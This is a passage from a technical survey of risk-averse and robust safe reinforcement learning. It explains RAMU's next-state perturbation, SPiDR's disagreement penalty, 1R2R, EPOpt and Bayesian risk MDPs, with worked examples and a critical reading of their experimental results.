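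Limited computation is a good reason to keep $n$ small for the whole-return objective, since every extra model requires a full evaluation of the policy. For one-step targets, an extra model often requires only another pass through the value network. If compute limits $n$ to five, the number used in Queeney and Benosman's experiments, the designer can raise $\eta$ to compensate. For normal values, $\eta\approx 1.12$ with five exact values gives an average margin of 0.75. This adjustment restores the average margin but still gives very rare models little weight, since it multiplies their probability by at most about 3.

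Nested sampling reduces chance variation by drawing $m$ next states from each model and averaging their values before sorting. In the example with a noise standard deviation of 3, the Wang margin with many sampled models is $0.75\sqrt{1+9/m}$. It falls from 2.37 with one next state to 1.06 with nine and 0.84 with 36. The same formula applies to the whole-return objective, with $m$ as the number of episodes under each model. When the noise is large, a designer with a fixed sampling budget should therefore use some of it to draw more samples from each model.

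If the simulator supports common random numbers, they are worth trying before nested sampling because they require no extra computation. They also help when comparing two similar policies, since both are then evaluated on the same models with the same random draws. They are unavailable when the only data are single transitions from a real machine and there is no reliable way to infer what the same chance event would have produced under another model.

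Three checks can catch most of these errors before a long training run:

- Replace $\mu$ with a single model. The risk-averse target should then equal the ordinary one on average, and any extra caution comes from chance variation.
- Draw 100 models, split them at random into 20 groups of five, and compare the average of the group estimates with the estimate from all 100. For standard normal values, the Wang scores would be about $-0.54$ and $-0.73$.
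- Keep the policy fixed, double $n$ and then $m$, and solve for its value again. If the value still moves noticeably, the targets have not converged, even if the training loss has.

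## Training with data from one environment

Computing a risk-averse target requires next states from several transition models. A team with one real machine, or with a simulator whose settings it can't change, sees only one next state each time the agent acts. Queeney and Benosman's algorithm, risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), generates the others by scaling the observed change in state up or down.

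### The perturbation

The agent acts in its one training environment as usual, and the program stores every transition. To use a stored transition from $s$ to $s'$, the program draws a random number $x$ and computes a new next state,

$$f(s,s') = s + (s'-s)(1+x), \qquad x \text{ uniform on } [-2\epsilon,\,2\epsilon].$$

With $\epsilon=0.10$, $x$ lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, so the new movement is between 80% and 120% of the observed one. A move from 0.50 to 0.60 with $x=0.2$ becomes a move from 0.50 to 0.62. If the state has several coordinates, each one gets its own $x$.

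Each value of $x$ stands for a different transition model, so the distribution of $x$ defines $\mu$ for that state and action. The program draws new values of $x$ each time it uses a transition, which makes this the every-step objective with a product distribution.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action in the training environment, and the program stores the transition with its reward and cost.
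2. The program picks a batch of 256 stored transitions and perturbs each next state $n=5$ times.
3. For every perturbed state it samples the policy's next action and computes two Bellman targets, one for the reward and one for the cost.
4. It sorts the five reward targets from lowest to highest and the five cost targets from highest to lowest, and takes a weighted sum of each list.
5. It moves two neural networks towards these sums. The networks are called critics, and they estimate the policy's discounted reward and discounted cost.
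6. It updates the policy using the critics.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the coordinate is the position of a cart on a track. Each step the cart spends beyond a limit further to the right incurs a cost of 1. The observed move is from 0.50 to 0.60, with a reward of 0.8 and no cost, and $\gamma=0.99$. The five draws of $x$ are evenly spaced for simplicity, and the critics' values are made up.

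| $x$ | Next position | Reward critic | Reward target | Cost critic | Cost target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.58 | 70 | 70.10 | 5.0 | 4.95 |
| −0.1 | 0.59 | 71 | 71.09 | 5.2 | 5.15 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 72 | 72.08 | 5.6 | 5.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 73 | 73.07 | 6.4 | 6.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 74 | 74.06 | 8.0 | 7.92 |

With the Wang weights for $\eta=0.75$, the combined reward target is 71.15, compared with 72.08 for the observed move alone. The combined cost target is 6.75, compared with 5.54. The longest move is the best case for the reward and the worst case for the cost, so the program gives it a small weight in the reward target and a large weight in the cost target.

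Each critic then takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its estimate for the original state and action and its new target. If the reward critic's estimate was 72, it falls slightly towards 71.15.

The policy update uses CRPO, an existing method for safe reinforcement learning. If the average estimated cost over the batch is within the budget, the program changes the policy to raise the reward, and otherwise to lower the cost. In either case, it samples 20 actions at each state in the batch, shifts the policy towards the ones that the relevant critic rates best, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

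RAMU does not change the policy update, so its caution comes entirely from the critics. When the cost critic's estimate is too high, training starts to reduce costs before the policy's real cost reaches the budget, which leaves a safety margin between the two.

### How big the margin is

Suppose a critic's value rises or falls in proportion to the movement, as the reward critic's does in the table. With five random draws and $\epsilon=0.10$, the Wang target then equals, on average, the ordinary target for a movement that is 6.3% too long or too short, whichever is worse. With unlimited draws, the figure would be 8.1%. This modest difference may be why Queeney and Benosman saw no meaningful improvement from a larger $n$.

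These margins add up over a run roughly as a faulty motor's effects would. The agent plans as if its motor were always about 6% too weak or too strong. This is a sensible lasting fault to prepare for, although the direction of the assumed error may change from one state to the next.

The protection is weaker for robots with many joints. Each coordinate has its own $x$, so good and bad draws within a single transition partly cancel. If 16 coordinates matter equally, the average adverse shift falls to about 1.6% of each movement. A longer torso or a heavier load changes many coordinates together, and those effects may not cancel.

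### The experiment

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems with built-in safety limits and adjustable physics. In Cartpole Swingup, a cart has to swing a pole upright. In the other four tasks, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot each have to walk in one task and run in another. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step has a safety cost of 0 or 1, so the budget of 100 allows a policy to break its limit on a tenth of the steps.

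| Tasks | What incurs a cost | Changed at test | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | Cart outside a set range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Walker Walk, Walker Run | Fast joint movement | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Quadruped Walk, Quadruped Run | Large joint angles | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

Every method trained for 1 million steps with five random seeds, and the finished policies were then tested across the test range. The main measure is how often a policy stayed within the safety budget, counted over all tasks and test environments.

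| Method | Safe policies | What training requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe reinforcement learning | 51% | One environment |
| RAMU with the plain mean | 74% | One environment |
| RAMU with the Wang transform, $\eta=0.75$ | 80% | One environment |
| Domain randomization, right parameter | 76% | A range of simulators |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | A range of simulators |
| Adversarial training | 82% | An adversary that interferes with the agent |

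The "right" parameter is the one that changes at test time, and training covered the middle half of its test range, such as torso lengths from 0.20 to 0.40. The "wrong" parameter was pole mass for the cart and contact friction for the robots. Randomizing it helped very little, so the 76% depended on having guessed which parameter would change. On each task, RAMU kept its costs within the budget at least about as reliably as the version that randomized the right parameter.

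Adversarial training is RAMU's strongest competitor in the table. It uses Tessler and colleagues' 2019 method, in which a second policy sometimes interferes with the agent's actions, here to raise its total cost. Its policies kept costs down on both quadruped tasks but less reliably on Cartpole Swingup, and they earned lower rewards on Walker Run and Quadruped Run. Queeney and Benosman say the two methods perform similarly overall. They prefer RAMU because it is undesirable to have an adversary interfere with a real machine during training. That seems right, and it is a better argument for RAMU than the safety figures, which put it two points behind adversarial training.

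The paper tested $\epsilon$ at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on Walker Run and Quadruped Run. Larger values, which are more cautious, kept costs within the budget over more of the test range but lowered the total reward. The paper settled on 0.10 because it gave strong safety without a meaningful loss of reward.

### Where the gain came from

With ordinary safe training, 51% of policies were safe. Perturbing the next states and taking a plain average raised this to 74%, and adding risk aversion raised it to 80%. Most of the improvement, 23 of the 29 percentage points, therefore came before risk aversion was added.

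The theory does not fully explain this result. The equivalence with a distributionally robust problem is uninformative for the plain average, whose ambiguity set contains only $\mu$ itself, so the equivalence can account for at most the last six points.

The size of the perturbations makes the result even stranger. The average of $x$ is zero, so the average next position in the worked example is still 0.60. Averaging the targets therefore changes them only where a critic's values curve. It leaves the reward target at 72.08 but raises the cost target from 5.54 to 5.98, because the cost rises steeply near the limit. For a smooth critic and a small $\epsilon$, the effect of averaging shrinks with the square of $\epsilon$, while the effect of risk aversion shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$, so one would expect risk aversion to account for most of the combined effect.

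There are at least two possible explanations. Costs that jump from 0 to 1 at a limit can make a critic curve sharply there, so even a little noise leads the policy to stay away from the limit. Or the perturbations may help the networks learn smoother and more accurate values, as small random changes to training data often do. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither depends on a coherent risk measure.

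The six points might also be noise. Five tasks and five seeds give 25 trained policies per method. A policy that is unsafe with a torso length of 0.45 is probably unsafe at 0.50 too, so testing it in more environments adds less information than the same number of independent tests would. In the extreme case where each policy is safe in every environment or in none, six points correspond to one and a half policies. The jump from 51% to 74% would correspond to about six policies, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

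### How fair the test was

Several choices probably favoured RAMU. Its values of $\epsilon$ were compared on the same changes in torso length and density used for the main results on those tasks, while adversarial training used the default rate of adversary updates from its original paper. A team preparing a robot for unknown conditions could not test $\epsilon$ on those conditions in advance, and would have to choose it some other way.

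Queeney and Benosman also deliberately chose strict safety limits. For each task, they looked for the strictest limit under which ordinary safe training still earned as much reward as training with no limit, or came closest to doing so. The ordinary policies may therefore have had little slack in their safety budgets before the environment changed.

The experiments omit an obvious comparison with an ordinary safe policy trained with a budget of 50 and deployed where the budget is 100. This change takes one line of code. It would reserve the same margin whether or not the policy's cost was sensitive to the model, whereas RAMU adds more margin where small changes in movement matter more. It is unknown whether this difference improves results on these tasks.

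These tests changed only one physical parameter at a time, but real environments can differ in several ways at once. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two strong robust methods, not including RAMU, on a simulated hopping robot and a pushing arm, changing the physics, the sensors and the timing all at once. Both methods fell below half of their normal scores and did worse than under any of the changes alone.

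### What stretching a movement leaves out

If the state doesn't change, then $s'-s=0$ and every perturbed state is the same as the observed one. RAMU then can't account for model uncertainty, however wrong the training environment is. For example, a robot that stands still in training might topple under a heavier load, but its targets don't reflect that risk.

The same applies to each coordinate separately. Suppose a robot drives straight ahead, from $(0.50, 0.30)$ to $(0.60, 0.30)$. The perturbation can change its final position along the corridor to 0.58 or 0.62, but can't move it sideways. If the real floor slopes towards a staircase to one side, none of the perturbed states is closer to the stairs. The perturbation also can't reverse a movement, because $1+x$ is always positive.

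Stretching also can't produce new kinds of event, such as a closed road, a locked door or a broken motor, because these aren't 20% larger or smaller versions of something the agent has already done. Delays between command and movement are a more common problem, and stretching represents them badly because the next state then depends on an earlier action. In tests by Chen and colleagues, delays reduced the hopping robot's score by about two thirds.

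The formula also assumes that the state is a list of numbers that one can sensibly stretch. That suits joint angles and speeds, but not map cells or the pixels of a camera image. Even joint angles can cause problems, because many programs record an angle as its sine and cosine. Perturbing the two separately usually gives a pair that doesn't correspond to any angle, so the critics evaluate a state that can't occur.

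The simulators in the experiment are deterministic, so a single observed next state describes the training model exactly. On a machine with random disturbances, the program would stretch the random part of each movement along with the rest, causing the same error as in the earlier gust example.

Queeney and Benosman concede that stretching is only one choice of $\mu$, and their framework allows others. An engineer who expects sideways slips could add a small sideways movement to some samples. But this requires domain knowledge again, which the method was meant to avoid.

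*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) also creates extra next states from one environment's data. It looks for the worst next state within a limit on how far that state may move, instead of drawing several at random and weighting them. It therefore suits a designer who can set a distance limit but has no probability distribution to use.

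### A successor with learned weights

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, call RAMU the state of the art in robust safe reinforcement learning and propose a replacement for its fixed weights. Their program adds random noise of ten or more sizes to the next state, and a neural network determines how much each size counts. The program then combines the resulting values with a Choquet integral, a weighted sum of sorted values that includes distortion risk measures as a special case. Unlike stretching, this noise doesn't vanish when the robot stands still.

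They compared the methods on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving the cart along a path, hovering a small quadrotor and flying it along a path. They ran each method with ten seeds. The table shows the results when noise alters physical properties such as the pole's length or the quadrotor's mass, the kind of change RAMU is meant to handle. Each entry gives the average return, then the proportion of constraint violations. PPO-Lagrangian and CUP are ordinary safe methods, and "Fuz" marks the versions with learned weights.

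| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP | RAMU | Fuz-PPO-Lagrangian | Fuz-CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance pole | 87 / 0.27 | 50 / 0.30 | 86 / 0.20 | 93 / 0.22 | 74 / 0.25 |
| Move cart | 91 / 0.21 | 77 / 0.18 | 79 / 0.14 | 112 / 0.22 | 100 / 0.14 |
| Hover | 142 / 0.28 | 117 / 0.14 | 120 / 0.17 | 156 / 0.13 | 139 / 0.14 |
| Fly path | 203 / 0.58 | 152 / 0.12 | 123 / 0.31 | 194 / 0.38 | 168 / 0.12 |

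RAMU had the fewest violations on the first task and tied for the fewest on the second. On the flight path, it did worse than plain CUP in both return and safety. Its return there was 123 and varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 48.

Wan and colleagues report that the Fuz versions had a higher return than RAMU in 83.3% of 36 comparisons, which cover four tasks, three kinds of disturbance and three Fuz versions. They also report lower risk in 52.8% of the comparisons, but that figure counts ties. In their table, the Fuz version had fewer violations than RAMU in 16 comparisons, the same number in 3 and more in 17, so the two approaches are about equally safe.

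When a sustained push disturbed the hovering quadrotor, RAMU's return fell to 28 and its violation rate was 0.59, both worse than for any other method tested. This fits the complaint that RAMU does little for a system that stands still. A hovering aircraft barely moves, so stretching its movements prepares it for very little. The result doesn't prove the point, because RAMU coped fairly well with a push while balancing the pole.

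It is doubtful whether the Choquet integral is responsible for the improvement. Its pessimism depends on a parameter $\lambda$, which has to satisfy

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1+\lambda g_k) = 1+\lambda,$$

where $g_k$ is the network's weight for noise level $k$. The main description passes these weights through a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. The only valid solution is then $\lambda=0$, and the integral becomes an ordinary weighted average in which the sorting makes no difference. (An appendix mentions a sigmoid instead, which would allow other values.) The network also learns its weights by matching the returns actually observed, and nothing in that goal favours caution. If the softmax description is accurate, this is another case in which averaging over perturbed states did the work. The violation rate fell or stayed level in 34 of the 36 comparisons between a Fuz version and the method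 it was built on.

### On larger robots

Chen and colleagues tested RAMU on larger simulated robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk and a Franka arm that had to open a drawer. They compared five methods built on PPO, a widely used training algorithm: plain PPO, domain randomization, training against an adversary that distorts the sensors, RAMU, and SPiDR, a newer method that randomizes the simulator and adds a penalty to the cost where the predictions of different models disagree. They ran each method with three seeds.

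High returns did not reliably indicate safety. The two humanoid policies with the highest returns stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. On the drawer task, domain randomization matched SPiDR's success rate of 99.6%, but it never kept the arm within its joint-strain budget, while SPiDR did so in 84% of episodes. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, especially SPiDR, scored high on both performance and safety in both tasks.

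This is encouraging for RAMU, particularly since, like plain PPO, it trained only in the nominal environment, while the other three methods trained in a range of conditions. But plain PPO, domain randomization and the sensor adversary had no cost constraint, so their poor safety scores may only show that agents ignore costs they aren't trained to limit. The comparison doesn't include a constrained version of PPO without perturbations, which would have shown how much RAMU's targets add.

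Adapting the method to PPO probably also weakens it. In the original, the critics alone decide which actions the policy should favour, so a cautious critic leads directly to cautious actions. PPO usually judges an action mainly by the rewards over the next several steps, and uses its critic to estimate the rewards after that. Wan and colleagues also applied RAMU to new tasks, and reported $\eta=0.75$ but no values for $\epsilon$ or $n$. Neither study therefore repeats the original experiment, and RAMU's 80% is still based on 25 policies from 2023.

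RAMU still requires less of the training setup than its rivals. Of the online and safe methods in Chen and colleagues' library, it is the only robust one that needs no altered environments, adversary or learned model of the dynamics. SPiDR is now a stronger option for teams that can vary their simulator, but RAMU is easy to try for those that can't. The plain average over perturbations is a sensible first version, since it has no $\eta$ to tune and delivered most of the gain.

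## Training with posteriors, ensembles and simulators

A team with a posterior, an ensemble of neural networks or an adjustable simulator can sample transition models instead of stretching observed movements as RAMU does. The best way to train depends on the source, because a posterior over a small MDP allows nearly exact optimization, a learned ensemble is reliable only near its training data, and a simulator can easily run complete episodes.

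### Posterior samples

Lobo and colleagues give two algorithms for maximizing their mixture of mean and CVaR over posterior samples. The first is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimization problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Let $f_\omega$ be the probability of sampled model $\omega$, and let $u(s,a,\omega)$ be $f_\omega$ times the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ under that model. With $p_0$ as the distribution of starting states, these visits satisfy

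$$\sum_a u(s,a,\omega) = f_\omega\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} p_\omega(s \mid s',a')\,u(s',a',\omega).$$

Returns are linear in $u$, and the optimization formula for CVaR adds only a threshold and one shortfall variable per model. Without further constraints, the program would find a different best policy for each model, which is no use to an agent that doesn't know the model. The 0-or-1 variables $\pi(s,a)$ force all the models to share one policy:

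$$u(s,a,\omega) \le \pi(s,a)\,\frac{f_\omega}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \sum_a \pi(s,a) = 1.$$

If $\pi(s,a)=0$, no model may use the action. If $\pi(s,a)=1$, the limit has no effect, because $u$ can never exceed $f_\omega/(1-\gamma)$ anyway.

The result is the best policy with one fixed action per state. Hospitals may prefer such a policy, since randomizing between treatments outside a medical trial can be unethical. However, it can do much worse than a policy that randomizes or uses the history, as in the two-door example.

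The second algorithm, soft-robust value iteration, handles larger problems by switching to the every-step objective. At each state, it solves a small linear program to find the action probabilities that give the best mixture of mean and CVaR over the sampled models. If the uncertainty is independent for each action, it can sort the models instead of solving the linear program. For continuous states, the algorithm represents the value function as a weighted sum of chosen features and fits the weights to states from simulated episodes. These episodes use the average model, so the fit may be poor in states that the agent reaches only under a bad model.

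Lobo and colleagues tested both algorithms on a pest-control problem with 51 population levels and five actions, from no pesticide to the strongest. They recorded 300 transitions from a single episode and drew 100 models from the posterior. With $q=0.3$ and equal weight on the mean and CVaR, the worst 30 models receive 65% of the total weight. There are about $4\times 10^{35}$ deterministic policies, but the program represents them with only 255 binary variables.

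The policy for the average model had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. A robust policy based on confidence regions reduced that risk but lowered the mean return and did not account for the heavy tail of losses. Both soft-robust algorithms achieved better trade-offs between mean return and CVaR.

The study scored the policies under the posterior, which favours an algorithm that maximizes that same score. The fitted model assumed that the pest population grew exponentially, but the true growth was logistic and levelled off. Scores under the posterior don't measure how much this error would cost a farmer.

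A second study used a simulator of tumour growth in which the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. Training used 100 posterior samples, and testing used 50 others. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the weight on CVaR, soft-robust value iteration beat two deep-learning methods, one whose objective left out the tail and one whose objective left out the mean, on both the mean and CVaR at $q=0.1$.

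On the training samples, raising $\lambda$ improved the CVaR and lowered the mean, as expected. This pattern did not quite hold on the test samples. Sampling error is a likely reason, since the test CVaR depends on only five models. A designer should therefore choose $\lambda$ using posterior samples that the algorithm has not trained on.

### Updating the posterior during the run

Lobo and colleagues' algorithms use a posterior that stays the same throughout the run. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, make the posterior $\mu_t$ part of the state and update it after every step. If $\theta$ is the unknown parameter and $\xi$ is the chance event at each step, such as customer demand, the lowest achievable cost score satisfies

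$$V_t(s,\mu_t) = \min_a\; \rho_{\theta\sim\mu_t}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi\mid\theta}\big[c(s,a,\xi) + V_{t+1}(s',\mu_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

The expectation averages over the randomness under a given $\theta$, and the risk measure accounts for uncertainty about $\theta$. If the risk measure is the mean, the problem is a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

In the two-door example, every policy had an every-step value of 0 under CVaR at $q=1/2$ without the update. With the update, the agent learns from a failed first try which door is open, so the second try succeeds and the value rises to 0.9.

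The drawback is that posteriors form a continuous space even when the original states don't. Lin and colleagues solve small problems exactly on a fine grid. Their faster algorithm fixes a CVaR threshold for each time step, approximates the value function with one function of $\theta$ per action, and improves the thresholds by gradient descent. Its cost estimate is never below the true optimum.

They tested these methods on two six-step problems. In the first, a gambler stakes up to 5 units per round, wins twice the stake with an unknown probability and otherwise loses it. In the second, a warehouse manager orders stock without knowing the average demand. Each method planned from 10 past observations, and the table gives averages over 100 such data sets, with variances in brackets.

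| Method | Gain, win probability 0.45 | Gain, win probability 0.55 | Inventory cost | Computing time, inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated posterior, CVaR at $q=0.6$, exact | 8.8 (9.9) | 17.8 (8.2) | 81.6 (5.2) | 2,951 s |
| Same, approximate | 8.3 (11.4) | 17.2 (6.5) | 83.6 (12.8) | 225 s |
| Single best estimate | 6.3 (26.5) | 18.0 (34.2) | 84.4 (54.2) | 2.6 s |
| Updated posterior, worst case | 2.4 (7.0) | 4.3 (4.5) | 83.3 (3.5) | 2,947 s |
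| Distributionally robust MDP | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 99.8 (0) | 2.4 s |

Updating with CVaR did well in both problems and varied much less between data sets than planning from a single estimate. With a win probability of 0.45, a gambler who always stakes 5 gains 10.5 on average. The single-estimate gambler always stakes 5 if the past win rate exceeds one third, and otherwise never bets. In the experiment, 40 of the 100 data sets led to no betting. The binomial distribution predicts about 27, so an unlucky set of samples probably exaggerated the gap between the two methods.

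The experiments don't separate the benefit of learning from that of risk aversion, because the table has no risk-neutral method that updates its posterior. Lin and colleagues found that more risk aversion made the gambler bet less and shifted the results towards smaller gains, which suggests that most of the improvement came from learning.

The worst-case gambler's gain of 2.4 is also odd. If the posterior gives some probability to every possible win rate, no finite record of wins rules out a rate near zero, so this gambler should never bet. The gain may come from approximating the posterior on a finite grid.

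These agents also learn without risk, because the gambler sees the result of every round even when it doesn't bet. A robot that avoids a doorway, by contrast, learns nothing about it. The method therefore suits problems where the agent can observe the chance events whatever it does, as with prices or weather.

### Learned ensembles and a fixed data set

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded transitions, with no further trials to correct a policy that exploits the learned model's errors on actions missing from the data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use risk aversion to prevent this. Their algorithm, 1R2R, works as follows:

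1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state, and keep the five with the lowest error on held-out data.
2. Start from a recorded state, let the current policy choose an action, and draw ten candidate next states from the ensemble.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated value and give them CVaR or Wang weights.
4. Pick one candidate with probability equal to its weight, store the transition, and continue from there for up to five steps.
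5. Train the policy and critic with an ordinary algorithm, using half recorded and half simulated transitions.

The critic learns the average of its targets, so picking low-value states more often has the same effect on average as weighting the targets directly. But 1R2R also continues each simulated run from the state it picks, which trains the policy more often in bad situations.

The chosen setting for 9 of the 12 standard data sets was CVaR at $q=0.9$ with ten candidates, which discards the best candidate. For normally distributed values, this lowers the average next-state value by only 0.17 standard deviations, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the reductions can accumulate to about 17 standard deviations. Recorded transitions have no such reduction, so the total is smaller where data are plentiful.

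Rigter and colleagues derive the size of the reduction in a simple case. Suppose the networks predict normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and their means differ with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. If the value changes by $K$ per unit of movement, CVaR subtracts

$$|K|\,\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(q))}{q}\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_A$ represents chance and $\sigma_E$ represents model uncertainty. If a risk measure is meant to cover only model uncertainty, including $\sigma_A$ is the error that common random numbers are designed to remove. 1R2R includes $\sigma_A$ deliberately, because the algorithm is meant to avoid bad outcomes whether they come from chance or model uncertainty.

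### How well 1R2R works

The standard tests use three simulated robots without random disturbances, on a scale where random actions score about 0 and an expert scores 100. On data recorded while training a mediocre policy, the Wang version scored 65.6 on HalfCheetah, 93.2 on Hopper and 88.4 on Walker2D. Without reweighting, the scores were 65.9, 55.3 and 92.7, so reweighting helped only on Hopper.

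By contrast, on data from random actions, training without reweighting failed in at least one run on each of Hopper and Walker2D, as the value estimates grew without limit. Risk aversion may therefore help mainly by keeping training stable.

Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes of two strengths to Hopper and Walker2D and measured the average score over the worst tenth of runs. The table shows their results averaged over the four combinations of environment and strength. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method that doesn't use a transition model, while CQL and TD3+BC use neither a transition model nor a risk measure.

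| Recorded data | 1R2R, CVaR | 1R2R, Wang | CODAC | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 31.2 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| All data from training that policy | 42.9 | 35.0 | 34.4 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Mediocre and expert policies mixed | 36.6 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

Rigter and colleagues say 1R2R with CVaR performs best on the first two kinds of data. The averages support this only for the second kind, which covers the widest variety of behaviour. On the mixed data, the two methods without risk measures did far better, even in the worst tenth of runs. Staying close to good recorded behaviour seems safer there than planning cautiously with a learned model.

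Two other tasks had more chance variation. In one, the agent had to exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline. 1R2R with CVaR scored 64.0 in the worst tenth of runs and 78.8 on average, compared with 31.4 and 99.7 without reweighting. A version with one network instead of five scored 61.3 in the worst tenth, so nearly all the benefit came from caution about random exchange rates rather than about errors in the model. In the other task, HIV treatment with uncertain drug effects, the worst-tenth scores were 53.9 for the full method, 47.3 with one network and 41.2 without reweighting.

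Keeping the best 15 of 20 networks, or drawing 50 candidates instead of 10, took more computation but gave similar or slightly worse results overall on the disturbed Walker2D tasks. Training only on simulated transitions gave much worse results.

The largest practical problem is tuning. Rigter and colleagues chose the run length and risk level for each data set by testing policies in the real task, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. They tuned most of the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a hospital with only past records could not repeat the procedure, and might get lower scores.

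### Training on the worst simulators

With a simulator, the designer can apply the risk measure to the return of a whole episode. EPOpt draws a set of simulators from $\mu$ and runs the current policy for one episode in each. It then improves the policy using only the fraction $q$ of episodes with the lowest returns. In the delivery example with $q=0.4$, a policy that favours route A would learn only from models 4 and 5.

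EPOpt keeps each simulator's settings fixed for an episode, so it needs no Bellman equation across models and can treat wheels that are worn in one place as worn in another. It can also update the distribution over simulators after a few runs on the real system. However, it wastes simulation, because at $q=0.1$ it discards nine episodes out of ten. An untrained policy also does badly in every simulator, so its worst episodes are a poor guide to which simulators are hard. Training therefore starts with all the episodes and later uses only the worst ones.

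EPOpt ranks single episodes, so chance also affects which ones it keeps, unless the designer averages several episodes per simulator.

### Penalizing disagreement

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep ordinary domain randomization and change only the safety cost. At each transition, the program asks $n$ simulators for the next state from the same state and action, adds up the variances of the predicted coordinates to get $v(s,a)$, and trains with the cost

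$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the penalty. The policy must keep the total of this higher cost within the original budget.

The justification is a bound on the real cost. Let $p^*$ be the real transition model and $D(p,p^*)$ the transport distance between its next-state distribution and a simulator's. If the expected future cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then

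$$J_{p^*,c}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mu}\Big[J_{p,c}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[D(p,p^*)(s,a)\big]\Big],$$

with the inner average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. Small errors matter because they accumulate. If $L$ is 1 per centimetre, $\gamma=0.99$ and the simulators are off by a millimetre at each step, the real cost can be up to 9.9 higher than the simulated one.

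A penalty at least as large as the second term would guarantee safety, but nobody knows $L$ or the distance to reality in advance. SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute for that distance. In the SPiDR paper, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a multiple of $v$ plus some correction terms exceeds the true distance. One of those terms depends on how far reality lies from the average simulator, and adding simulators doesn't reduce it. The guarantee therefore holds only if $\lambda$ is large enough and reality is close to the simulated range.

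An example of failed domain randomization from As and colleagues shows this limit. In every simulator, the higher-reward action has a 55% chance of leading to a costly state, and the lower-reward action has a 50% chance. The real probabilities are 60% and 55%, and the budget allows 55%. Training picks the higher-reward action, which exceeds the budget in the real environment. The simulators are all identical, so no risk measure over them would change this choice. SPiDR's penalty can help here only by acting like a smaller budget.

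As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, then ran them on the real machines. SPiDR stayed within its safety budget on both. Domain randomization met the same budgets in simulation but exceeded them on the real machines. The race car also performed better with SPiDR, because the other policies often overshot the target.

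RAMU completed 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. This is the most direct evidence against using RAMU alone on a real robot. But RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in one simulator, and nobody tested it with domain randomization. The two methods performed comparably on simulated tasks from the suite used in RAMU's original experiments.

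SPiDR also tests training with a smaller safety budget, a simple alternative that RAMU's experiments leave out. On the real race car, even a training budget of zero didn't keep the cost within the limit, partly because the algorithm failed to find a policy that met that budget. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomization safe either.

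As and colleagues varied the number of simulators per transition in three tasks. Eight were enough to meet the budget, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. Choosing $\lambda$ is harder. They suggest starting with a penalty about as large as the cost and lowering it after trials on the real system. The first trial is safe only if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough.

Unlike CVaR, the variance penalty depends on the units of the state. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000, so the designer must rescale $\lambda$. SPiDR also penalizes disagreement that has no effect on safety, such as uncertainty about the angle of an arm that can't hit anything. Such disagreement doesn't affect CVaR if the critic's values are accurate, but they may not be in unfamiliar states.

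### One measure or two

1R2R applies one risk measure to chance and model uncertainty together. SENTINEL, by Eriksson and colleagues, gives each its own:

$$\rho_{E,\,p\sim\mu}\big(\rho_A(Z \mid p)\big).$$

The inner measure $\rho_A$ accounts for random variation in the return $Z$ under one model, and the outer measure $\rho_E$ accounts for differences between models. The combination is coherent if both measures are. If $\rho_A$ is the mean, the formula reduces to $\rho(J_{p,r}(\pi))$.

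For normal distributions, the joint approach combines the two standard deviations as the square root of the sum of their squares, while separate measures add them. The table shows the margins when the standard deviation from chance is 3 and CVaR uses $q=0.1$.

| Standard deviation from model uncertainty | One joint CVaR | CVaR for each | Mean for chance, CVaR for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
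| 1 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 5.3 |

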